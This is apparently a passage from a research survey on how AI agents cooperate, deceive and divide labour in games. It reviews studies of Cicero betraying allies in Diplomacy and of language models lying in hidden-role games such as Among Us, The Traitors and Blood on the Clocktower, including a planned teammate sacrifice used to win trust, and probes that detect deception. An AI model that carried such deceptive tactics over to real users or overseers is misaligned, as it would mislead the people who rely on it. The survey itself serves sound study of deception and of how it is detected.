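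In the prisoner's dilemma stories, both sides cooperated 47% of the time on average. Adding the payoffs as numbers made the jointly best outcome 10.6 percentage points less common across the prisoner's dilemma and a second game, Chicken. Equilibrium outcomes, in which neither player could do better by changing only its own choice, became 7.7 points more common. With only the numbers and no story, the models reached the equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection, about 91% of the time.

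Adding numerical payoffs to the story lowered cooperation by 15 to 30 points in the GPT-5 family and a few other models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o hardly changed. Defection in a bare payoff table is therefore poor evidence of how a model will treat a partner in a realistic situation, and a model that cooperates in a story may stop once it sees the numbers.

A story may also change the game by introducing concerns that the payoffs leave out. For example, a model that reads about autonomous weapons may take into account the civilians who would suffer in an arms race. If it chooses arms limits for their sake, the choice does not reflect trust in the rival state.

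Comparing the prisoner's dilemma with the stag hunt helps separate trust from this kind of cooperation. Trust is reason enough to cooperate in the stag hunt, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where exploiting the other side brings a higher payoff. The table shows how often both sides made the cooperative choice in the stories.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
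| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B behaved like players that trust others but look after themselves. They took the risk when mutual cooperation was also best for them and defected when exploiting the other side benefited them more. Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, cooperated most where defecting would have benefited it more. Trust can't easily explain this pattern, which suggests a general preference for cooperating that doesn't depend much on what the other side will do. However, the two columns come from different stories, and in some of the stag hunt stories the safe choice may simply have sounded more responsible.

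Some models exploit a partner they have reason to trust. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other. Each would most like to go straight while the other swerves, but if neither swerves, they crash. Cobben and colleagues added messages or contracts to the stories, which told each player that the other would swerve. Many models responded by going straight, and crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. The models believed the assurance, or at least acted on it. Expecting a partner to cooperate also led to exploitation in Akata and colleagues' experiment.

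More reasoning doesn't necessarily make models more cooperative. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado compared models with and without explicit reasoning in six economic games. The reasoning models cooperated less and were less willing to punish those who broke the group's norms. In repeated games, groups that contained more reasoning models earned less in total. This could mean that reasoning makes models less trusting, or that it makes them better at noticing when selfishness earns them more. A dictator game would help distinguish these explanations. The recipient can't respond, so a model that had only become less trusting would give as much as before.

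### Promises in Diplomacy

Promises in these games concern one or two choices, but in the board game Diplomacy they are a large part of play. Seven players each control one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then write down their moves in secret and reveal them all at once. Taking a defended territory requires support from other units, often a neighbour's, so players need allies. The rules do not force anyone to keep a promise, and an ally who has moved their armies away from a shared border is easy to attack.

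*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, an agent built at Meta to play the game. A planning program predicts what the other players will do, partly from their messages, and chooses Cicero's moves. A language model then writes messages that fit the plan. In 40 online games against people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game.

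Cicero's developers described it as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *AI deception*. In one of their examples, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea at England's expense. It then promised to support England there, and told Germany that England had been fooled.

Much of the disagreement is about when a promise has to be true. Cicero's messages were meant to match its plan at the time of writing, but it made a new plan every turn. It could offer an alliance it planned to keep, then attack the ally a turn later because the position had changed. Whether that is deception depends on what Cicero planned when it made the offer. It is betrayal either way, because the ally relied on a promise and Cicero exploited this, so an agent can betray others without lying to them. The North Sea case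 is more serious because, on Park and colleagues' account, Cicero had already agreed to the attack when it reassured England.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) later examined Cicero's communication in about two dozen new games with people, totalling more than 200 player-hours. They converted messages into a formal notation to compare what players said with the moves they made. Cicero consistently outplayed the people but struggled with both persuasion and deception. Its victories came mainly from good tactics, so they are weak evidence of whether it can win an ally's trust or deserves it.

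A more direct test would start just after Cicero has promised not to attack a neighbour. Researchers could run the next turn many times, with the neighbour's border defended in half the runs and open in the other half. If Cicero attacks mainly when the border is open, its earlier restraint was not evidence that it would keep its promises.

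## Deception and its detection in hidden-role games

In hidden-role games such as Werewolf and Among Us, the secret minority normally has to hide its role to win, whereas Diplomacy players can choose whether to keep their word. Hidden-role games therefore seem well suited to testing whether agents can deceive others and whether the others notice. A win does not prove that the minority deceived anyone, though, because it can also win by killing quickly or staying out of sight.

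### What counts as deception

Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, give a formal definition for artificial agents. An agent S deceives an agent T about a claim if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes the claim, and the claim is false.
3. S does not believe the claim.

The definition treats belief and intention as patterns of behaviour, so researchers can apply it to a program without deciding whether the program has a mind. T believes a claim if T acts as it would after observing that the claim was true, and would have acted differently after observing that the claim was false. Under the test in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), S intentionally causes an outcome if S would be willing to choose a different policy once that outcome was guaranteed anyway.

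In the paper's example, an army, S, is either strong or weak and can hold its ground or retreat. T then decides whether to attack. Suppose one army in ten is weak, and T gains 1 point by attacking a weak army and loses 1 by attacking a strong one. A weak army gets 2 points if T leaves it alone, plus 1 point for retreating. Strong armies always hold their ground.

If weak armies also hold their ground, attacking is worth 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8 to T, so T stays away. If a weak army retreated, T would know it was weak and attack, and the army would get 1 point instead of 2. If T could never attack, the weak army would retreat and get 3 points. It therefore holds its ground only to prevent the attack, and this works because T treats it as a strong army, so S deceives T without saying anything.

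The definition also covers harder cases. A Crewmate in Among Us may name the wrong room because it has lost track of where it was. This is an honest mistake because the Crewmate believes what it says, even if the others eject an innocent player as a result. An Impostor that has just killed someone in another room may say "I was in Admin with Green", which was true a minute earlier. This true statement is deception if the Impostor makes it to convince the others that it was nowhere near the body.

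A bluff that the rules require is still deception, since the definition makes no exception for games. But the rules affect what the bluff reveals about the agent, because an agent that lies when its role requires it may be honest otherwise. The rules also make listeners more careful, and a bluff that nobody believes is only attempted deception.

The hardest case is a learned habit. A reinforcement-learning Impostor might loiter near the Crewmates' workplaces only because doing so earned higher rewards in training, without representing anyone's beliefs. It can still pass the test for intention, because the habit would have earned no extra reward if the Crewmates had never voted anyone out. An agent can therefore deceive in this formal sense without having a theory of mind, so showing that it has one requires further evidence.

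### Impostors without language

In the video game Among Us, Crewmates do jobs around a spaceship while Impostors kill them one by one, and the survivors hold meetings to vote on whom to eject. *Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2022) adapts the game into a gridworld without language. Four Crewmates collect fuel cells and take them to the centre of the ship, while one Impostor can freeze Crewmates for the rest of the game with a short-range beam. A vote starts every 200 steps, or as soon as a Crewmate outside the beam's range sees the Impostor fire. Each vote lasts 25 steps, during which players can see one another's votes and change their own.

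The researchers trained five agents together for a billion steps and repeated this ten times. During training, each network also had to predict who the Impostor was and received the right answer afterwards. The runs settled into three patterns:

- In five runs, the Impostor usually won by freezing Crewmates.
- In three runs, the Crewmates usually won by voting out the Impostor.
- In two runs, the Crewmates usually won by delivering enough fuel.

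When the researchers used a standard agent without the extra training signals, the Impostor came to dominate by freezing in all ten runs.

Kopparapu and colleagues call these patterns equilibria, meaning states in which learning gets stuck rather than equilibria in the game-theoretic sense. One team wins so efficiently that the other rarely gets the rewards it needs to learn a counter-strategy. An Impostor that dominates in this way may have deceived its opponents, or it may have frozen them before they learned to vote properly.

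Some Impostors learned to freeze only isolated Crewmates, but they could have done so without understanding that a witness would tell the others. Firing in front of a witness starts a vote that may make the Impostor lose the game, so it could learn to fire only when it sees just one other player. The roles also never changed during training, so the Crewmates always faced the same Impostor network and could learn to recognise quirks in how it moved without inferring its goal.

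In one game, the Impostor fired at a pink Crewmate and missed. The other players apparently couldn't tell which of the two had fired, and voted out the pink Crewmate. The Impostor benefited from a false belief, but there is no evidence that it had planned this.

A better test would use the players' limited view. They see nine squares ahead but only one behind, so an Impostor that takes account of what others see should be willing to fire when the only bystander is facing away. As in the food-competition gridworld, adding a wall after training would make the test stricter.

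### Three ways to score deception

Language-model agents can also lie in words, and researchers score this in three main ways.

The simplest measure of how well players deceive or detect deception is the win rate, which also depends on movement, luck and the opponents. For example, many wins in the Secret Mafia contest described earlier followed an opponent's illegal move.

Another method is to have a person or a language model read the game record and label the lies. This shows how the hidden players behave, but not whether anyone believed them. The judge must also distinguish lies from mistakes, which are common. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, measured a hallucination rate of 64.5% per meeting in Among Us agents that kept free-form notes. These agents often referred to rooms they had never visited. A judge that only compares statements with the facts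 would count these mistakes as lies and would miss true remarks that mislead.

The third method measures the effect on listeners. Before and after a meeting, researchers ask each Crewmate how likely it thinks each other player is to be an Impostor. The score is the average fall in suspicion of the Impostor:

score = average of (suspicion before − suspicion after)

Suppose three Crewmates' suspicions of an Impostor are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before a meeting and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5 afterwards. The earlier values minus the later ones are −0.3, +0.1 and −0.1. The score is the mean of these differences, −0.1, which is negative because the Crewmates became more suspicious on average.

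The Impostor's lies may still have worked. Perhaps another player reported seeing the Impostor near the body, and all three suspicions would have risen to 0.7 if it had stayed silent. In that case, speaking kept the average 0.3 lower, at 0.4. To measure the effect of the lies, researchers would have to replay the same meeting with a silent Impostor.

### Good liars or poor detectors

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us: A Sandbox for Measuring and Detecting Agentic Deception*, had language models play a text version of the game. Models trained by reinforcement learning were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. They also trained linear probes on models told to pretend to be dishonest, and these probes detected deception in the game with an AUC above 0.95.

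The probes could be useful for monitoring because they don't need a judge to interpret what was said. But a probe may respond to a model's dishonest role, whether or not a particular statement is meant to mislead. Comparing the probe's scores on an Impostor's lies with its scores on the same Impostor's harmless remarks would help distinguish the effect of the role from that of intent to mislead.

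*The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about deceiving and detecting deception. Three traitors play against seven faithful players. Each day the players talk and then vote someone out, and each night the traitors remove a faithful player. The table shows averages over ten games per model.

| Model | Traitors who survived | Faithful players' votes that hit a traitor |
|---|---|---|
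| DeepSeek-V3 | 33% | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 10% |

Curvo suggests that the ability to deceive may grow faster than the ability to detect deception. But every player in a game was a copy of the same model, so we can't tell from these games whether GPT-4o's traitors survived because they lied well or because GPT-4o's faithful players judged badly. Putting GPT-4o traitors among DeepSeek players, and the reverse, would separate the two explanations.

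The 10% figure is still far below what guessing would achieve. After the first night, a faithful player has eight others to choose from, three of them traitors, so a random vote is right 37.5% of the time. Something was steering GPT-4o's votes towards innocent players, possibly the traitors' arguments or a tendency to follow the first accusation.

Another of the game's measures, the "deception effectiveness score", is clearly unreliable. It is meant to be the share of rounds in which the traitors get the group to eliminate a faithful player. All three models score 1.00, although two thirds of the traitors in the DeepSeek games did not survive. The score may include the night eliminations, which require no deception.

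### Detecting Impostors from behaviour alone

*SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removes conversation. Five Crewmates and two Impostors move around a gridworld, then each votes based on what it has seen. One model controls all the Crewmates and another all the Impostors. Language models navigate badly, so a planning program suggests routes and actions.

Across six open models, only 29.9% of the Crewmates' votes were for an Impostor. With everyone alive, guessing would give 33%, because two of the six other players are Impostors. That rate can rise later in the game, reaching 50% when three Crewmates and both Impostors remain. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

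The Impostors won about 93% of games, but this is poor evidence that they deceived the Crewmates. Shindo and colleagues attribute most of the imbalance to Crewmates running out of time for their tasks, and say that settings such as how often Impostors can kill may also have contributed.

The low detection rate is hard to interpret too. In about 16% of votes, the Crewmates said that they had no useful evidence, and this may often have been true. A Bayesian observer like those used to infer goals could show how many Impostors can be identified from the available evidence. If that observer also found only a third of them, the models' low detection rate would be due to limited evidence rather than poor reasoning.

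The evidence seems to have helped Crewmates somewhat. Shindo and colleagues classify 63% of votes as based on weak cues such as erratic movement, and 44% of these votes were right, compared with 29.9% overall. If both figures covered the same set of votes, the remaining votes would have been right only about 6% of the time, so the researchers more likely averaged the two figures in different ways. In many other votes, Crewmates trusted an Impostor because it seemed to be working on tasks. This inference is reasonable given what they saw, but an Impostor can exploit it without saying anything.

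### AmongUs-X: measuring more than wins

Mirakhor's AmongUs-X is the largest of these studies, with 8,718 games played by 21 models from seven families. (The abstract mistakenly refers to 21 families.) In 1,920 of the games, copies of one model played both sides. In the other 6,798, one model played the Crewmates and another the Impostors. The program records where everyone has been, so researchers can check every alibi. It also prompts the players for their suspicions and voting intentions before and after each meeting. Mirakhor calculates eight measures from this data.

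| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Detection accuracy | How close a player's suspicions are to the true roles, using squared errors |
| Deceptive efficacy | How far Crewmates' suspicion of an Impostor falls during a meeting |
| Social influence | How much the other players' voting intentions change during a meeting |
| Belief volatility | How much one player's suspicions change during a meeting |
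| Consensus within a team | How far teammates agree on whom to vote for |
| Alibi grounding | Rooms both claimed and visited, as a share of all rooms claimed or visited |
| Zero-shot coordination | Whether teammates spread out over the map and give matching accounts |
| Objective viability | A combination of progress (tasks or kills) and survival |

Suppose an Impostor has visited Admin, Storage and Reactor but claims to have been in Admin and Medbay. Admin is the only one of the four rooms on both lists, so the Impostor's alibi grounding is 0.25. If it kills two of four Crewmates and survives to the end, its progress is 0.5 and its survival is 1. Objective viability is the harmonic mean of progress and survival, so an agent that survives without making any progress scores zero. This Impostor scores 2 × 0.5 × 1/(0.5 + 1), or about 0.67.

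Some of the metrics' names overstate what the metrics measure. "Social influence", for example, measures how much the other players' votes changed during a meeting, regardless of who caused the change. A player that stayed silent while a witness exposed the Impostor would get a high score.

#### Ratings that track detection but not deception

When different models played each other, Mirakhor rated each model separately as Crewmate and as Impostor, based on its share of wins. The Crewmate ratings correlated strongly with detection (0.81) and with agreement among the Crewmates (0.83). The second correlation makes sense because a correct suspicion is of little use unless enough players vote the same way.

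The Impostor ratings correlated at only 0.22 with deceptive efficacy and 0.47 with objective viability. Two other rating methods gave similar results. A high rank as an Impostor is therefore poor evidence that a model is good at reducing suspicion, since the model may have killed efficiently and said little.

Deception may still have been useful. With only 20 models, the correlation of 0.22 could plausibly be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.42. Objective viability also includes kills, which are the main way for Impostors to win, so some correlation with winning is built in.

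In the games between copies of the same model, Mirakhor describes the link between winning and deceptive efficacy as essentially flat, but the table of results gives a correlation of 0.65. The correlation probably has more to do with how well the listeners detected Impostors than with how well the Impostors lied. Models that were poor at detecting Impostors also tended to become less suspicious of them, and in these games each Impostor's listeners were copies of itself. The games between different models are better evidence because they partly separate the Impostor's ability from that of its listeners.

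#### Did the Impostors deceive anyone?

In the games between copies, every model's average deceptive efficacy was negative, ranging from −0.167 to −0.005. These averages don't support Mirakhor's conclusion that Impostors won without ever successfully deceiving anyone. The model with an average of −0.005 had a standard deviation of 0.15 over 311 measurements, so suspicion must have fallen in many meetings and risen in others. There was also no comparison with silent Impostors, so even where suspicion rose, lying may have kept it from rising further.

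The design makes lying easier in some ways and harder in others than in an ordinary game. After a kill, the program gives the Impostor an alibi and a choice of three kinds of lie. A filter rejects speeches in which the Impostor confesses or admits having been in the room where the victim died. With the filter on, the share of Impostor statements containing a false alibi rose from 17.8% to 54.6%. The program also compares players' claims with its records and can mark a claim as "LIE DETECTED" for the listeners. The scores therefore show more about how well models defend prepared lies to listeners who have a partial lie detector, and less about whether models can invent good lies themselves.

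The method also depends on Crewmates reporting their suspicions accurately. Mirakhor finds that in games between different models, stated probabilities were off by less than two percentage points on average. But in the table that reports this result, Impostors make up only 2% to 6% of the players being judged. With one or two Impostors among five to seven players, the share should be at least 20%. Unless the table counts something other than ordinary suspicions, it contains an error. If Impostors were this rare, a model could appear accurate by always giving a probability close to zero.

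The results show why a single overall rating is misleading. Mirakhor tested 37 pairs of models, then swapped the roles within each pair. In 26 pairs, the Crewmates did better whichever model played them, so the role mattered more than the model.

### Deceiving by action

Text games leave out much nonverbal deception, so *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) moved Among Us into the 3D game Minecraft. The players are vision-language models, which process both images and text. They walk around, carry out missions, attack each other and talk in meetings. The researchers identified 23 kinds of deceptive act, such as pretending to do a mission, fleeing after a kill or inventing an alibi, and had a language model label them in the game records.

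In 192 games with various agent designs, the acts most closely associated with Impostor wins were killing when no witness was near (correlation 0.43) and fleeing afterwards (0.41). False alibis had no association with winning (−0.02), and accusing someone else had a weak one (0.16). Ahn and colleagues conclude that non-verbal deception mattered more than verbal deception.

The scoring rules explain part of this. Each unwitnessed kill brings the Impostors closer to winning, so these kills would correlate with winning even if they misled nobody. Talk, including false alibis, also had little chance to affect the result because votes rarely decided the game. The Crewmates won 105 of the 192 games, but only 7 of those by voting out the Impostors. They won nearly all the others by finishing their missions first.

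In a comparison of 12 models, the three best Impostors pretended to do missions 6.6 times as often per game as the three worst. In the earlier games, however, pretending to do missions had no positive association with winning (−0.07). The 6.6-fold difference is based on only six models, and a good Impostor may survive longer and so have more time to pretend. Ahn and colleagues warn that this behaviour may partly reflect general skill at the game.

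The agents also needed help keeping track of other players. Impostors with only a first-person view made no kills in ten games, so in the main experiments both sides received a map showing the other players' last known positions. An Impostor that avoids witnesses in these games may be reading the witnesses' positions from the map rather than working out from the scene what they can see.

### Clocktower Bench

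*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) provides the best evidence that newer models can plan a deception around what others will infer. Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, had language models play Blood on the Clocktower. As in Werewolf, a secret evil team kills players at night, and everyone votes on an execution during the day. The good team wins by executing the evil team's leader, the Demon. Players also have special powers, many of which give them information about the others.

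In one game, GPT-6 Astra controlled the evil team and Claude Opus 5.5 the good one. The Demon, a player named Harper, pretended to be the Investigator, a good player who learns who might be evil. Another good player, the Undertaker, learns the role of whoever was executed, so one of Harper's teammates, the Baron, offered to be sacrificed. It wrote privately, "I'm expendable, especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper." Harper accused the Baron, the village executed it, and the real Undertaker confirmed that it had been evil. Harper became the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

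The accusation was true, so a count of false statements would miss the most effective part of the plan. The private message also explains the purpose of the sacrifice in advance, which was to have the Undertaker learn a fact and draw the wrong conclusion about Harper. This is much better evidence of intention than an isolated Crewmate freezing in *Hidden Agenda*. However, sacrificing a teammate to gain trust is a familiar tactic among people who play these games, and the models' training data probably includes descriptions of it. Patel chose this game for its impressive play, so it shows what the models can do but not how often they do it.

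Over 386 games, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, ended up about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released seven months earlier. By the Elo formula, it should win about 92% of games between them. It is unclear from the ratings how much of the gap comes from better lying, better detection or better planning.

In each game, one model controlled the whole good team and another the whole evil team, so teammates shared the same habits, as in self-play. A copy of GPT-6 Astra may understand another copy's hints more easily than a human or a different model would. The good players are also likely to make the same mistakes, because an argument that convinces one copy of Claude Opus 4.6 will often convince the others. In a mixed team, one sceptic might be enough to expose the plot. The ranking does not measure how well GPT-6 Astra would conspire with unfamiliar partners, or deceive a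 table of different models or people.

### Skill at lying and the tendency to lie

In all of these games, the hidden players' roles give them a reason to deceive. The prompts in *The Traitors* tell traitors to use deception, and AmongUs-X even supplies the lies. Success in such games is evidence of skill at deception, but it is little evidence of whether a model would deceive a user or a colleague when nobody had asked it to.

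The skill still matters for safety, because a model that cannot deceive anyone is less of a risk whatever its inclinations. To measure the tendency to deceive, researchers would have to give a model an honest role and a reason to lie. A Crewmate could, for example, help its team by claiming to have seen a kill that it only suspects. Researchers could vary how much the lie would gain and whether the prompt mentions honesty, then count the statements that contradict the model's own records. They would need those records to identify lies because many false statements are mistakes, as the agents with free-form notes show.

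A model's tendency to deceive can also distort measurements of its skill at deception. In the earlier version of Among Us that Mirakhor adapted, Impostors sometimes confessed to their kills. Mirakhor treats this as strategic incompetence and added the filter to prevent it. But a model trained to be honest might also confess because it tends to avoid lying, and its low win rate would look the same as one caused by a lack of skill.

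## Division of labour

In hidden-role games, the rules decide who is an Impostor. When agents share out ordinary work, such as cleaning a river or cooking a meal, their roles can come from three sources:

- Fixed roles are habits from training. One agent always cleans and another always picks apples, whoever they are with.
- Assigned roles come from a designer. A prompt might tell one language model to plan and another to carry out the plan.
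- Responsive roles depend on what the others are doing. An agent cleans because nobody else is cleaning, and stops when enough others have started.

Roles suggest that an agent is reading the intentions of others only if they change in response to what others do, and even then the agent may be following a simple rule. The winning agents in the Melting Pot contest stopped cleaning when enough other players were in the water, which they could do by counting the players without inferring what they wanted. Some agents in the three-landmark experiment had fixed roles, and usually failed when others had taken the landmarks they normally went to.

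### Telling fixed roles from responsive ones

Suppose agents A and B have two tasks, cleaning and picking, and in every episode one of them cleans while the other picks. Watching a single episode won't reveal what kind of roles they have, but a record of many episodes can. The useful measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

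H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known, both measured in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a certain outcome has 0.

If the roles are fixed, A always cleans and B always does the other task. The task of an agent picked at random has 1 bit of uncertainty, and learning which agent was picked removes all of it. But B's choice provides no information about A's, because A's choice was never uncertain.

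If the roles are responsive, A cleans in half of the episodes and B takes whichever task is left. Knowing that an agent is A then doesn't help predict its task, but knowing that B is picking shows that A is cleaning.

| Roles | Information between identity and task | Information between the agents' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Responsive | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The pattern in the second row might also have other causes. For example, whichever agent starts nearer the river might clean it, or a designer might swap the agents' instructions at random between episodes. To rule out such causes, a researcher can force one agent to do a randomly chosen task and see whether the other takes the remaining one.

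Another good test is to pair an agent with a copy of itself. Because A's role is fixed, two copies of it both clean and neither picks apples. Two copies of a responsive agent can still divide the work if something breaks the tie, such as a random first move.

### Chemistry, cleaning and cooking in Melting Pot

Leibo and colleagues designed Melting Pot to penalise fixed roles. The test draws each focal player independently from the trained agents. If half of these agents were cleaners and half were pickers, two focal players would be of the same kind half the time. In universalisation mode, copies of one agent fill every place, so all the players would be of the same kind every time.

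In Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, players carry molecules around a map to make them react. Two cycles of reactions produce food, and both use up energy. Players can make new energy only by combining side products from the two cycles, so the group has to keep both running. OPRE agents did well in self-play and in the other scenarios, but poorly when copies of one agent filled every place. Leibo and colleagues conclude that some agents had learned specialised roles that relied on others to do the rest. Focal groups playing alongside bots could still contain a mixture of specialists, so their good scores are consistent with this conclusion.

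In Clean Up, seven players share an orchard and a river, and they have to leave the apples to clean the river. In both the 2021 tests and those of Agapiou and colleagues, only the reward-sharing agents did significantly better than random play. This probably has more to do with the agents' motives than with their ability to divide the work. Cleaning earns a selfish agent nothing directly, so it may leave the river dirty even if it can tell who is cleaning.

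In one Clean Up scenario, four bots clean much of the time whatever the three focal players do, so the focal players should just eat. In another, three bots never clean, so the four focal players have to do all the cleaning. An agent that behaves suitably in both must be responding to something about its partners. However, the second scenario is one of those in which a weak exploiter inflates the normalised scores.

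Some of the bots also respond to what other players do. One cleans only while at least two other players are cleaning, and the more "suspicious" ones wait for three. But these bots only follow the designers' scripts and take no account of why anyone is cleaning.

In the cooking games, no agent in the 2021 tests scored above random, even in self-play. Scores were also very low in version 2.0, which Agapiou and colleagues attribute to the rewards used in training. Most earlier research on these kitchens gave agents extra rewards for steps towards a finished dish. Agapiou and colleagues left these out to treat all the games alike, so agents had to stumble on a whole sequence of correct actions before they earned anything. The low scores are therefore almost no evidence about division of labour, because the agents had not learned to cook.

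### Bayesian delegation

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, built agents whose roles are responsive by design. They work in gridworld kitchens based on the video game Overcooked, where cooks chop ingredients, put them on a plate and deliver the dish. The agents see the whole kitchen but cannot communicate. Their method, Bayesian delegation, infers goals from actions much as the Bayesian observers did, but the agent then uses the result to choose its own job. At every step, each agent does the following:

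1. It lists the possible allocations of agents to subtasks. Two agents and two subtasks give four allocations, including two in which both agents work on the same subtask.
2. It gives each allocation a prior probability. This is zero if a subtask cannot start yet, and higher for allocations that would take less time.
3. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the softmax rule to calculate how likely everyone's moves would be under each allocation.
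4. It picks the most probable allocation and plans its own part. If the others have different subtasks, it predicts their movements and keeps out of their way. If they share its subtask, it plans as if one planner controlled them all, then carries out its own share.

The priors start afresh whenever the agents finish a subtask or a new one becomes possible.

Suppose A and B have to chop a tomato and a lettuce. The prior is 0.3 for each way of splitting the work and 0.2 for each way of doing one job together. A steps towards the tomato. As in the earlier example with the key and the coin, this step has a probability of 0.88 if A is going for the tomato and 0.12 if it is going for the lettuce. B's step is equally likely for either job, so it does not change the probabilities.

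| Allocation | Prior | Prior × probability of A's step | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tomato, B lettuce | 0.3 | 0.264 | 0.53 |
| Both tomato | 0.2 | 0.176 | 0.35 |
| A lettuce, B tomato | 0.3 | 0.036 | 0.07 |
| Both lettuce | 0.2 | 0.024 | 0.05 |

B therefore goes for the lettuce. If A had stepped towards the lettuce, B would have gone for the tomato.

In this calculation, B reasons as an outside observer would, using actions that everyone can see and leaving out what it privately knows about its own plans. This helps the agents reach similar conclusions about who is doing what.

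Wang and colleagues compared the method with four simpler agents in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. The table shows the average number of steps the agents needed, up to a limit of 100.

| Agent | Two of the same type | Three of the same type | Paired with other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 48.3 |
| Starts with equal priors | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
| Never updates its beliefs | 37.6 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
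| Never shares a subtask | 71.6 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| Ignores what others are doing | 71.1 | 75.9 | 63.4 |

The agent that never updates its beliefs has the same sensible priors as Bayesian delegation, so the difference between the two shows how much inference from a partner's behaviour contributes. In pairs, that agent was only about two steps slower, which is within the margin of error. Most of Bayesian delegation's advantage over the two weakest agents must therefore come from good priors and from being able to work on a subtask together.

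Inference helped more in groups of three. It also helped when a counter divided the kitchen and the recipe was a salad. Neither cook could make the salad alone, and the ingredients could be combined in three different orders. Agents that did not learn about each other had to choose the same order by chance. They often got stuck, each holding an item that had to be combined with the other's.

On average, the advantage of Bayesian delegation almost disappears when it is paired with other types of agent. This comparison slightly understates its performance, because the other types could be paired with Bayesian delegation but it could not be paired with itself. With the agent that ignores others as a partner, Bayesian delegation took 58.9 steps, compared with 63.3 for the agent that never updates. It also helped the agent that never shares a subtask, which needed 71.6 steps with another of its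 own type but 59.1 with Bayesian delegation. However, all five types used the same ready-made list of subtasks, so they differed less from one another than they would from a person or a separately developed program.

In a further experiment, 45 people watched scenes of two agents cooking and rated which subtask each was working on. Bayesian delegation matched their ratings better than the four simpler agents did. However, an agent using Bayesian delegation cannot tell when it has finished its part of a shared job. For example, after passing the last ingredient across the counter, it still treats the chopping on the other side as its task instead of moving on.

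### Unfamiliar partners in Overcooked and Hanabi

*OvercookedV2* (2025) argues that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing whether agents can work with partners they have never met, although it has become one of the most popular tests of this. The researchers added to the training situations that might arise with an unknown partner, and concluded that most failures with new partners came from not having seen such situations. For example, a stranger might leave a plate where the agent has never encountered one, and the agent could then fail even if it understood its partner perfectly.

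High scores in Overcooked can be misleading too. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes a trained pair of language-model agents that did well in a kitchen where each could reach everything. Alone in that kitchen, one agent still made four deliveries and the other made two, so each had learned the whole job. In another kitchen, where each cook could reach only some of what the recipe required, the pair averaged 7.6 deliveries and each agent made none alone. The agents clearly depended on each other, but the layout determined their roles, because a cook who can reach only the ingredients and plates has no other job to choose.

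*OvercookedV2* introduces a version of the game in which agents have different information. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a kitchen from this version where only one agent sees the recipe. The other has to infer it from what its partner carries and puts in the pot. During training, the program swaps the two ingredients separately in each agent's view, so the agents cannot settle on a private code such as carrying one ingredient to mean the other. The agent that cannot see the recipe might still succeed by following a rule such as "fetch what my partner fetches", without inferring its partner's intentions. Researchers could test for this by using a partner that sometimes picks up an ingredient only to clear a path. An agent that infers intentions should not add that ingredient to the soup.

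Private codes are a serious problem in Hanabi, where players cannot see their own cards and depend on hints about them. One agent may treat a hint as an instruction to play a card at once, while another treats it as a reason to wait. Mirakhor recorded games by expert-level agents that averaged 23.0 out of 25 in self-play but scored 1.8 when paired with agents from other training runs.

BEACON, Mirakhor's method for avoiding this, first sorts the recorded games by style of play and trains a specialist in each style. It then trains one agent to respond well to all the specialists. Finally, this agent improves through live play, while the program guesses the hidden cards and simulates how the game might continue with different specialists.

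BEACON scored 24.2 when paired with versions of itself from other training runs, but only 13.5 with agents trained by other methods. The best earlier method, TrajDiv, scored 12.2 with such partners, a difference within the margin of error. BEACON has a clearer advantage in training, which took about 3 billion steps instead of 27 billion.

Mirakhor also had 30 people who were new to Hanabi play with three of the agents. The table compares their results with the agents' scores when playing with programs trained by other methods.

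| Agent | With unfamiliar programs | With people |
|---|---|---|
| BEACON | 13.5 | 17.5 |
| OBL | 4.4 | 17.0 |
| SAD | 7.2 | 2.1 |

An agent's success with one kind of unfamiliar partner is a poor predictor of its success with another. OBL did worse than SAD when paired with programs but far better when paired with people. OBL's training is designed to avoid private conventions, which may suit beginners who have none of their own.

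### Roles among language models

Language-model agents often have assigned roles. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) gives the example of MetaGPT, which prompts models to act as different members of a software team. *Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes such systems from groups without assigned roles, where researchers observe what structure emerges. If an agent plans because it was told to, its planning is not evidence that it worked out what the group needed.

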